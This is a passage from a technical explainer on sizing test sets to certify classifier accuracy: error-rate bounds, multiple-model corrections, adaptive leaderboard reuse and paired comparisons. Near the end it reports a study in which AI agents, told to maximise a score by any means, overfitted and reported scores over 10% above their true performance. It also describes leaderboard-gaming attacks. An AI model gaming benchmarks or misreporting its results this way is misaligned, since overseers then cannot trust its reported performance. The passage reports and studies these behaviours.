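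They suggest a way to reduce the count. If the model explains an answer by giving a definite procedure, such as a program for multiplying numbers, the evaluator can credit it with every question that the procedure covers. If sound procedures cover half the questions, the evaluator samples only from the other half, where an error rate of 0.00104 is low enough, and the count falls to about 2,880 labels. This relies on the strong assumption that the model really used the stated procedure and applies it every time. Their appendix reproduces a 2023 conversation in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers with plausible explanations.

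### How often a good classifier passes

The 2,995-label test protects whoever relies on the certificate, but it is hard on the classifier's owner. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the threshold, gets all 2,995 examples right with probability

0.9995²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.22.

The classifier therefore fails the test more than three times in four, even though its error rate is below the threshold. To pass 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.0035%, or 1/28 of the threshold.

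Allowing a few errors helps, provided that the test has more labels. The owner chooses a number of errors k and finds the smallest n at which a classifier with an error rate of r makes k errors or fewer with probability at most δ. For r = 1% and one allowed error, this means

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

and the smallest such n is 473. The table gives the counts for two thresholds. The last two columns show how often a classifier passes if its true error rate is half or a fifth of the threshold, and they are almost the same for both thresholds.

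| Errors allowed | Labels for "below 1%" | Labels for "below 0.1%" | Passes at half the threshold | Passes at a fifth of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 | 46% | 93% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 57% | 98% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 16,959 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 2,902 | 29,058 | 94% | over 99.9% |

Every row carries the same 5% risk of a false certificate, so extra labels benefit only the owner, by raising the chance that a good classifier passes. The number to buy depends on the classifier's likely error rate. If that rate is a fifth of the threshold, allowing three errors is enough. If it is half the threshold, a 90% chance of passing takes about 25,500 labels with up to 17 errors allowed, 8.5 times as many labels as the zero-error test.

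The owner has to choose the row before labelling. Someone who plans for no errors, finds one, and then labels another 1,747 examples to use the second row gives the classifier two chances to pass. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

An owner who does find an error can still report the exact upper limit for the labels already collected. One error in 2,995 gives a limit of 0.16%, which Langford's test set bound makes valid at 95% confidence. Langford also gives a looser version that needs only a calculator. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most

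ê + √(2ê·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2·ln(1/δ)/n,

where ê is the measured error rate. With no errors, this limit is twice the exact one, so the 0.1% claim would take 5,992 labels.

This inequality is a theorem that holds at every n, so it determines a test set's size only after someone has decided how high the upper limit may be and how many errors to expect. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of recommendations for building machine-learning datasets, nevertheless states that the size of a test set must satisfy it.

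### Tolerance as a share of the error rate

Some owners need an estimate and not only a ceiling, for instance to predict how many complaints a spam filter will cause. A sensible tolerance is then a share of the error rate itself, such as 25%. Dividing the standard error by the error rate E gives

√((1 − E)/(nE)) ≈ 1/√(nE).

Since nE is the expected number of errors in the test set, the relative precision depends almost entirely on how many errors the test set contains. For example, a table in *error in error*, on the website 37steps, gives a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points for a 1% error rate measured on 10,000 test examples. About 100 errors are expected in that case, and the standard deviation is a tenth of the error rate.

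The next table gives exact 95% intervals as multiples of the measured error rate.

| Errors found | Labels at a 1% error rate | Labels at a 0.1% error rate | 95% interval, as a multiple of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.48 to 1.84 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 0.67 to 1.43 |
| 77 | 7,700 | 77,000 | 0.79 to 1.25 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.81 to 1.22 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

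Estimating the error rate to within 25% of its true value therefore takes about 77 errors, however rare errors are. 37steps treats the normal approximation as accurate enough from ten expected errors, but the first row gives reason not to rely on it there, because the exact interval extends 84% above the measured rate and only 52% below it.

Speaker recognition, in which a program decides whether two recordings come from the same person, has a convention called Doddington's Rule of 30, which requires at least 30 observed errors before anyone relies on an error rate. With 30 errors, the measured rate is within about 30% of the true one roughly nine times in ten. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a software package for evaluating such programs, recommends the rule and applies it separately to misses, where the program rejects the right speaker, and false alarms, where it accepts the wrong one.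 A program with a 1% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would need about 3,000 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 30,000 from different speakers. Making the program stricter reduces false alarms, so at a strict enough setting any test set will contain too few of them to measure their rate.

### The rule of 100 errors

Researchers in handwriting recognition settled on a larger number. Guyon, Haralick and colleagues (1997), in *Data Sets for OCR and Document Image Understanding Research*, had nearly five million handwritten characters, which 40 institutions had donated, and needed to decide how many to hold back for testing. They used the normal approximation with a relative tolerance β:

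n = (z/β)² × (1 − E)/E,

where z = 1.65 for a one-sided claim at 95% confidence. The chapter states that β = 0.05 and E = 1% give fewer than 10,000 characters, but those values actually give about 107,800. A β of 0.2 gives about 6,740, which fits the chapter's conclusion. It is also consistent with the guarantee that Guyon published with other colleagues a year later, because if the measured rate is at least 80% of the true rate, the true rate is at most 1.25 times the measured one.

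*What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998) gives a guarantee for handwritten character recognition when the expected error rate is around 1% and the test set has at least 10,000 statistically independent characters. If the best recogniser has an error rate of E on the test set, then with 95% confidence the expected error rate is no worse than 1.25E. At the same confidence level, a difference of 0.3E between the error rates of two recognisers is significant.

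The part about a single recogniser is conservative. With 100 errors in 10,000 characters, the exact one-sided limit is 1.18 times the measured rate, and about 56 errors would be enough for a limit of 1.25 times. The part about two recognisers has less margin. If their errors are unrelated, the difference between two error counts near 100 has a standard deviation of about 14, so a gap of 30 errors is just over two standard deviations.

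The general rule is to collect 100/E test examples, where E is the error rate, so that about 100 errors are expected. Guyon (2003), in *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, used it to size the test sets of a machine-learning competition. One task was to tell cancer patients from healthy people by the proteins in their blood. The entries' error rates weren't known in advance, so Guyon used the 15% error rate of a simple baseline classifier. This gave 100/0.15 ≈ 667 examples, and the organisers kept 700 for testing. The best entries also had error rates of about 15%. If their error rates had been 5%, they would have made only about 35 errors each on the test set.

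The classifier in the running example is 95% accurate, so its error rate is 5% and the rule of 100 errors gives 2,000 labels. One percentage point is a fifth of that error rate, so a margin of ± 1 point takes a similar number, about 2,200 with the exact interval. The difference grows as the classifier improves. At 99% accuracy, ± 1 point takes about 750 labels with the exact interval, while the rule of 100 errors takes 10,000.

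The guarantee requires independent characters, but characters written by the same person resemble one another. Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues suggest that 100 characters from each of 100 writers would be enough, but because of this resemblance, the institutions that donated the 1997 data wanted at least 1,000 from each of at least 100 writers.

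## How does the budget grow with the number of models?

An owner often wants to deploy the best of several classifiers, and can score them all on the same labelled test set. That set must be large enough to make a misleading score unlikely for every candidate, because the highest score is the one most likely to be inflated by luck.

Suppose ten classifiers are each 95% accurate and make unrelated mistakes. The owner tests them on 2,200 labelled examples, about enough to measure one such classifier to within a percentage point using the exact interval. Each classifier has a 1.6% chance of scoring 96% or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 14%. In that case, the owner would pick the top scorer and overstate its accuracy by at least a point.

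### The union bound

The union bound is the rule that the chance of any of several failures is at most the sum of their chances. An evaluator who wants all k intervals to be right with probability 1 − δ can therefore give each one a failure probability of δ/k. The rule holds however the failures are related, which matters here because the models all answer the same test examples. With δ/k in place of δ, Hoeffding's count becomes

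n ≥ ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²).

Scoring ten times as many models therefore adds about 11,500 labels at ε = 0.01, the same as dividing δ by ten, and a thousand models need less than three times as many labels as one. The table uses the running example's ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Its near-exact column uses the normal approximation for accuracies near 50%, with a failure probability of δ/k for each of the k models.

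| Models | Hoeffding | Near-exact, 50% accuracy | Hoeffding ÷ near-exact | Bernstein, all models at least 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 | 9,600 | 1.9 | 3,751 |
| 10 | 29,958 | 19,700 | 1.5 | 6,092 |
| 100 | 41,471 | 30,300 | 1.4 | 8,433 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 | 41,100 | 1.3 | 10,774 |

The advantage of exact calculation over Hoeffding's inequality shrinks as models are added, just as it does when δ falls. Bernstein's inequality, which uses low variance, keeps its advantage because its count and Hoeffding's are both proportional to ln(2k/δ). Bernstein's count is smaller by a factor of 4.9 for any number of models. With many good models, a trustworthy lower limit on their accuracy therefore saves far more test examples than exact calculation does.

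After collecting the labels, the evaluator can compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each of the k models with a failure probability of δ/k. If 100 models share 10,000 labels and one of them gets 9,500 right, its interval extends about 0.8 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 0.7 above. If it were the only model, the interval would extend a little over 0.4 points each way.

The count k has to include every model that anyone scored, not just those in the final report. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's rating scale.

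### Shared labels and separate grading

These counts grow slowly because the evaluator tests every model on the same labelled examples. If they drew a fresh test set for each of 100 models and kept the same joint guarantee, the total would be 100 × 41,471, or about 4.1 million labels.

Models can share one set of labels when the correct answer exists before any model responds, as with spam or multiple-choice questions. When models write free text, a grader has to judge each model's answer to each question, so the number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of models even if the questions are the same. At $10 an answer, which is within the range that Leyton-Brown and Shoham give, grading 100 models would cost about $41 million, while a shared answer key at $10 an entry would cost about $415,000.

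Running the models also costs money, even if a program does the grading. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, cite a cost of $9,337 for one evaluation on HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. Their method uses earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions for each new model. It needs up to five times fewer questions per model than random sampling for the same interval width, though the total still grows with the number of models. The intervals cover accuracy on a fixed list of questions and rely on a large-sample approximation. A simple guaranteed interval for the same method would have a half-width of 1.57 with 1,200 questions, which is useless because accuracy always lies between 0 and 1.

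### How many models can 10,000 labels support?

An owner who already has a test set can solve Hoeffding's formula for the number of models instead:

k = (δ/2) × exp(2nε²).

With 10,000 labels, a tolerance of two points and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's exponent is 8, which limits k to 0.025 × e⁸, or 74 models. For accuracies near 50%, two points is four standard errors, and the chance of a larger error is about 0.0063% under the normal approximation. Dividing 5% by that chance raises the limit to about 790 models. If every model is at least 95% accurate, Bernstein's exponent is 36.9 and the limit is about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ models.

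Exact tails multiply the number of models a test set can cover by about ten here, whereas low variance multiplies the exponent in that number by 4.6. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, found a similar effect when a benchmark ranks classifiers. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a bound based on Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of error shrinks as labels accumulate. The same labels then supported exponentially more comparisons.

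The number of models a test set can certify also depends exponentially on the tolerance. At ±1 point, 10,000 labels are too few for even one model by Hoeffding's inequality. They are enough for one model by the near-exact count, and for 467 by Bernstein's inequality if every model is at least 95% accurate.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) does this calculation for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, and the 66 classifiers in the study were 75.6% accurate on average. At that accuracy, exact binomial tails and the union bound can show with 95% confidence that the measured accuracies of 257,397 models are all within one percentage point of their true accuracies, compared with 550 models using Hoeffding's inequality.

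### When results shape the next model

All of these counts assume that the models were fixed before the test set was drawn. But developers usually use one model's score to decide what to build next, which is called adaptive reuse of the test set. The next model then depends on which examples happened to be in the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to its score. Adding up the failure chances of the k models the developer built doesn't fix this, because a different test set would have led to different models.

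*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how large the error can be. The attacker answers a yes/no test at random many times, keeps the attempts that scored at least half, and submits their majority answer to each question. Each kept attempt agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random attempts on 10,000 questions, the final submission scores about 57% on the test set but would get only half of new questions right. For 1,001 models fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would limit the error to 2.3 points.

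Only the last submission in this attack depends on earlier results, so one adaptive step is enough to break the guarantee. The inflation grows as √(k/n), whereas the union bound's margin grows only as √((ln k)/n).

### Counting the possible histories

The union bound still works if it covers every model the developer could have built. Renggli and colleagues limit the number of possible models by returning only a pass or a fail for each one. The first model is fixed, the second has two possible versions because it depends on one answer, and the third has four. After H models there are at most 2^H possible sequences of answers, and replacing δ with δ/2^H covers them all. The developer may make random choices, provided the pass/fail answers are their only information about the test set.

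Each additional answer doubles the number of histories, which adds ln(2)/(2ε²) labels, or 3,466 at a tolerance of one point. The count therefore grows in proportion to the number of models instead of its logarithm. For 32 models, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, Renggli and colleagues compare three designs:

| How developers use the results of 32 models | Labels |
|---|---|
| They see no results until the end | 63,381 |
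| They see pass or fail after each model, on one test set | 156,956 |
| They see pass or fail after each model, with a fresh test set each time | 2,028,192 |

These counts are one-sided, and the two-sided versions of the first two are 3,466 higher. At two seconds a label, the adaptive count of 156,956 labels takes one person about 87 hours. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical for 32 models, so they reject the adaptive count at this tolerance. At a tolerance of five points, the adaptive count is 6,279.

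In the running example, with δ = 0.05 and a two-sided interval, certifying 32 models takes 35,774 labels if the developer sees no results and 129,348 if the developer sees whether each one passes or fails. If every model the developer might build is at least 95% accurate, Bernstein's inequality reduces these counts to 7,274 and 26,301.

The counting argument doesn't help when each model's exact score is returned. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so k models can have (n + 1)^(k−1) score histories, as Mania and colleagues note. For the 32 models in the table, the argument requires about 2.3 million labels, more than using a new test set for each model.

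Renggli and colleagues also offer a hybrid scheme. The developers learn of every failure, but after the first pass the owner retires the test set, and the developers can then use it freely for building models. While a test set is in use, every earlier model must have failed on it, so there is only one possible history. That leaves just 32 models to cover, and the count is again 63,381. If one model passes partway through the 32, the owner needs a second test set and 126,762 labels in total, which is still below 156,956. Two such passes bring the total to 190,143, which is above it. The scheme therefore suits tests that models rarely pass, such as a requirement to beat the current model by ten points.

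### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder also limits what developers learn, but it is designed for competitions with thousands of submissions. It compares each new model's test error with the best error so far. If the new error is lower by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it keeps showing the old best. The Ladder aims to report the accuracy of only the best model so far.

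An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by a step of size η only about 1/η times. The timing and new scores of those improvements determine the whole history, so the number of possible histories grows far more slowly than 2^H. The resulting error is of order (ln(k)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, which publishes every score, the majority-vote attack can produce an error of order √(k/n).

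The theorem requires many labels when the tolerance is small. For a total tolerance of one percentage point and δ = 0.05, it requires about 36 million labels even for 32 submissions, because it allows for hundreds of tiny improvements. The 2^H argument needs fewer labels for up to about 16,000 submissions, but submitters learn only whether each model passed or failed.

Blum and Hardt therefore tested a practical version, which sets the step from the measured variation between the new model and the previous best. This version has no formal guarantee. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, its scores stayed close to the true values, while the ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly inflated. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, the Ladder changed the rankings only slightly.

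Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, get a more useful guarantee by revealing only whether a model beat the previous best and by capping the number of improvements. With 5,000 labels, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and ±4.7 for the seventh. At most 14 million feedback histories can lead to the seventh improvement, compared with 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, without the cap. In the running example, the same cap would reduce the number of labels needed for 32 models from 129,348 to 95,721. The guarantee covers only the models that set a new best.

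The Ladder also has weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that makes the leaderboard badly misleading when the test set is small.

### How reused test sets have held up

Evidence up to 2019 suggested that popular public test sets had survived years of reuse better than researchers had reason to expect, given that exact scores were published and thousands of people built on them. When researchers built new test sets for the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures, accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10. The models kept nearly the same order, and newer models were still better. If developers had been fitting the old test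 sets, the newest models should have lost the most. The researchers attributed most of the fall to small differences between the old and new images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public rankings on Kaggle with final rankings on data that competitors could not test against, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that models make similar mistakes. On average, two of their 66 ImageNet classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. A test set that happens to contain too many easy images therefore inflates the measured accuracy of all the models. The union bound adds the probabilities of these errors in measured accuracy as if they never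 occurred together, so it overstates the chance that at least one occurs. If all k models were identical, certifying them would take only as many examples as certifying one.

Taking the 85% similarity into account raises the number of models that ImageNet supports about fourfold. The saving in labels is modest, since the same 257,397 models would need roughly 45,000 labels instead of 50,000. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are unrelated, the test set supports about 100 million models. Both figures assume the models are fixed in advance, so they only partly explain why adaptive reuse did so little damage.

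Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set inflates reported accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets, tried 30 random combinations of training settings for each type of model, and chose the best combination using either the test set or separate data. Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on the smallest dataset, which had 2,767 examples in all. Tuning every type of model on the test set never changed which type came first, but tuning only one type that way often moved it ahead of a rival it would otherwise have trailed.

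The settings in this experiment were random and did not depend on earlier scores, so the ordinary union bound with k = 30 covers each search. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from each result could produce larger gaps.

Bertran and colleagues tested such a method, using AI agents that repeatedly changed a model and checked its score. Across eight datasets, the scores the agents saw stayed close to scores on data they never saw. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful recipes are short. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent given a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) came within 5% of the original result or beat it. There are fewer short recipes than long ones, so the union bound has fewer models to cover. But if we count every possible string of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a one-point tolerance still takes about 1.9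 million labels, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't provide a usable certificate.

The same agents overfitted when they had direct access to the checking examples and were told to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the score they reported was more than 10% better than their score on unseen data.

Blum and Hardt had suggested another explanation, that researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the best result and so behave as if they were using the Ladder. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports scores on several criteria, because many more models can then be the best at something. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of labels needed still grows only as the logarithm of the number of submissions k. If the number of criteria grows in proportion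 to ln k, the number of labels needed grows as √k in the worst case.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random combinations of two existing models and using the results to build a final combination. When the leaderboard showed only new records on one overall score, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average. When it showed per-task scores for every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks, this happened in 95.2% of trials on average. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has a similar effect.

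## How many labels show that one model beats another?

Suppose the owner of a 95%-accurate spam filter has a new version and wants to know how much better it is, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. One method is to certify each filter's accuracy to within half a point, with half the failure probability each, and subtract. By Hoeffding's inequality this takes

ln(4/0.05)/(2 × 0.005²) ≈ 87,641 labelled emails,

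nearly five times the 18,445 for one accuracy at ±1 point. If the owner knows that both filters are at least 95% accurate, Bernstein's inequality reduces the count to 17,236, which is still far more than necessary.

Subtracting separate estimates of the two filters' accuracy takes more labels than necessary because it allows for the worst case, in which one filter is overrated by half a point and the other underrated by half a point. If both filters sort the same emails, an unusually easy batch tends to raise both scores, so much of the error cancels in the difference between them.

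### The variance of a difference

To use this cancellation, the evaluator compares the filters email by email. For each email, let D be 1 if only the new filter is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of D is the accuracy gap Δ. D² is 1 when exactly one filter is right, which can happen only when their answers differ, so the mean of D² is at most the disagreement rate d. The variance of D is at most the mean of D², so it is also at most d.

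D is never more than 1, so the proof of Bennett's inequality works with D in place of the correctness indicator and d in place of the variance. If D̄ is the measured gap on n examples,

Pr(|D̄ − Δ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−n·d·h(ε/d)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u,

and the count is

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(d·h(ε/d)).

Two filters that are each at least 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of emails. There are only two categories, so every disagreement is a mistake by one of the filters, and each filter is wrong on at most 5% of emails. With d = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, h(0.1) ≈ 0.0048412 and n is 3.6889/0.00048412 ≈ 7,619.8, which rounds up to 7,620 emails.

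Most of this saving comes from the low variance of D. D ranges over an interval of length 2, so Hoeffding's inequality applied to D requires 73,778 emails, only 16% fewer than bounding the two accuracies separately.

### Thirty-two comparisons in ease.ml/ci

Renggli and colleagues built this calculation into ease.ml/ci, their system for retesting a model after every change. Their main example has 32 comparisons, a tolerance of one point and δ = 0.0001, and developers see no results until the end. The baseline method applies the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality to each accuracy at half a point:

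ln(2 × 32/0.0001)/(2 × 0.005²) ≈ 267,385 labels.

If each new model disagrees with the old one on at most 10% of examples, Bennett's inequality gives

ln(4 × 32/0.0001)/(0.1 × h(0.1)) ≈ 29,048 labels,

about a ninth of the baseline. The 4 is there because the bound covers errors in both directions and the system reserves half of δ for checking the disagreement rate. If developers see a pass or fail after each model, the counts are 641,684 and about 67,700.

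Measuring the disagreement rate takes no labels, because it only requires running both models on unlabelled examples and counting how often their answers differ. With more than two categories, both models can give different wrong answers, so the disagreement rate may exceed the share of examples on which exactly one is right, but it is still an upper limit on that share.

The check has its own margin of error, so under a rule of "at most 10%, give or take one point", a model whose true disagreement rate is almost 12% can pass. Planning for 12% raises the 29,048 labels to about 34,700. By the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, the check also needs about 66,800 unlabelled examples across the 32 models.

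Renggli and colleagues also applied the method to a real sequence of models from SemEval-2019, a language-processing competition. One team had submitted eight successive models that classified the emotion in a message as happy, sad, angry or other. Measuring the change in accuracy at each of the seven steps to within two points, with δ = 0.002, requires 44,268 labels by Hoeffding's inequality. The organisers had published only 5,509 test items. But successive submissions never differed on more than 10% of their answers, so Bennett's inequality requires about 5,080 labels, and the published test set was large enough. If the team gets feedback after each model, the count rises to about 6,630 labels, and the 5,509 items support a tolerance of only 2.2 points.

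### Labelling only the disagreements

If two models give the same answer, D is 0 whatever the correct answer is. An evaluator who only wants to know the accuracy gap can therefore leave those examples unlabelled and still count them in n. At a 10% disagreement rate, this cuts the labelling by a further factor of ten.

For one comparison at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, Renggli and colleagues get 2,188 labels, which one person can produce in about three hours at five seconds each. Allowing for 32 comparisons raises this to about 2,905 labels per comparison, or four hours. Later comparisons reuse earlier labels, so the total never exceeds the 29,048 examples in the pool.

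The next table returns to the running example, with one comparison at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Disagreement rate | Examples both models must answer | Expected disagreements to label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 7,620 | 762 |
| 5% | 3,928 | 196 |
| 2% | 1,705 | 34 |

Halving the disagreement rate cuts the number of labels needed to about a quarter, because it roughly halves both the number of examples and the share of them that need a label. Checking a small update to a model therefore takes far fewer labels than checking a replacement built from scratch.

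The drawback is that the evaluator learns the gap but neither model's accuracy. In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) tried to recover the new model's accuracy by adding the gap to the old model's known performance. Their models screen recordings from implanted heart monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The old and new models disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, so experts labelled 93% fewer recordings than usual. The old model had correctly rejected 72.7% of false alarms in an earlier study, and adding the gap gave an estimate of 87.5% for the new one.

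A second, fully labelled set of 1,372 recordings gave 88.9% for the new model, close to the first estimate. But it gave 81.4% for the old model, well above the assumed 72.7%, and the gap between the models was 7.5 points instead of 14.8. The new model was better in both analyses, but the two estimates of its absolute performance agreed only because the old model's higher score largely offset the smaller gap.

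Labelling only the items on which two models disagree may also be insufficient if the evaluator ranks them by something other than accuracy. The F1 score, which is common when one category is rare, is twice the number of correctly flagged positives divided by the number of actual positives plus the number of flagged items. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them truly positive. Model A flags six items and model B flags three of those six, so they disagree on three. Only one of those three is truly positive, so B classifies one more item correctly than A. If both models flagged the other three positives, B also has the higher F1, 0.86 to 0.80. If neither model flagged them, A has the higher F1, 0.20 to 0.

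Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared 3,200 pairs of models, each on 500 test items. Settling which model had the higher F1 took an average of about 121 labels, including about 55 for items on which the two models disagreed. Accepting a model up to 0.01 worse on F1 cut the total to 75. These rankings hold for the 500 items but are not guaranteed to hold for new data.

### An exact test on the disagreements

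Often the owner only wants to know whether the new model is better. Suppose two spam filters each sort 2,000 emails, and the new one gets 1,900 right and the old one 1,880. Their separate 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are 93.95% to 95.91% for the new filter and about 92.9% to 95.0% for the old one. These intervals overlap, so they don't establish which filter is more accurate.

Suppose also that the filters disagree on 60 emails, and the new filter is right on 40 of them and the old one on 20. If the filters were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The chance of 40 or more heads in 60 tosses is 0.67%. Doubling this to include equally large leads for the old filter gives a p-value of 1.3%, so the evaluator can reject equal accuracy at the 5% level after labelling these 60 emails.

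This is the exact form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. For b examples that only one model gets right and c that only the other does, with c the smaller number, the p-value is

2 × Σ (b + c choose k)/2^(b+c), summing over k from 0 to c,

or 1 if b and c are equal. The more common version compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution, which is an approximation for large samples.

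The approximate and exact versions of the test can disagree even on large test sets. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two open language models, gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 questions of the HellaSwag benchmark. Gemma scores 82.47% and Llama 82.02%. On 544 questions only one model is right, Gemma on 295 and Llama on 249. The approximate p-value is 0.049 and the exact one is 0.054, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a p-value of about 0.40, which loses nearly all the evidence that the models differ.

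Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact McNemar test because it is too cautious. Across 9,595 settings with up to 100 pairs, it never wrongly rejected equality more than 3.7% of the time, although 5% was allowed. They prefer the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a split of 7 to 1, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. The mid-p test's false rejection rate stayed below 5% in every setting they tried, but nobody has proved that it always does, so a certificate should use the exact test.

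### Planning for a gap

An interval of ±1 point proves that the new model is better only if the measured gap exceeds one point. When the true gap is exactly one point, that happens only about half the time. A planner who wants to detect such a gap reliably has to choose the test's power, which is the chance that it finds a real difference. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the normal approximation gives

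n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of D)/Δ² ≈ 7.85 × d/Δ²,

where d is now the share of examples on which exactly one model is right. The number of informative labels is about 7.85 × (d/Δ)². For a one-point gap this means about 7,840 examples and 780 labels at d = 10%, or 2,350 examples and 70 labels at d = 3%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version for language models whose scores can be fractions. In the worked example, two models have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and the goal is to detect a three-point gap between them. Miller gets 969 questions and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The example uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference in scores, but the stated assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, so 727 questions are enough.

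Standard sample-size calculators can lead to a larger mistake. Many return the number of examples for each of two separate test sets, and a user who knows that the models' results are correlated may multiply that number by 1 minus the correlation. This gives half the correct count, because the difference in accuracy depends on both models' variances and the calculator's output accounts for only one. Kotawala gives the example of models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3. Three common calculators lead to 515 questions this way, but the paired test needs 1,028.

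Published comparisons often use fewer labelled examples than this. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined GLUE, a popular set of language tasks that includes SST-2, which had 1,821 test sentences and a best score of 97.2%. They estimated that a new model had to be about 1.02 percentage points better on SST-2 for a significance test to have 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.57 points.

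Kotawala found the same problem on newer leaderboards. In 40 comparisons between small open models, every gap of two points or less was too small for its benchmark to detect with 80% power, and every gap above five points was large enough. *HellaSwag* would need 20,255 questions, about twice its size, to detect the gap between gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B. In another public comparison, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis.

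A language model that chooses its words at random can answer the same question differently on a second run, which adds another source of variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces it, and requires no extra labels if there is already an answer key. In a second example from Miller, with the variance corrected as above, moving from one to ten answers per question lowers the smallest detectable gap on 198 questions from 12.9 points to 6.8.

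### One label each from imperfect annotators

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. Human annotators make mistakes, so benchmark builders often collect three or five labels per example and keep the majority answer. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a fixed and large enough labelling budget, collecting one label on each of many examples gives a better chance of picking the better of two classifiers than collecting several labels on each of fewer examples.

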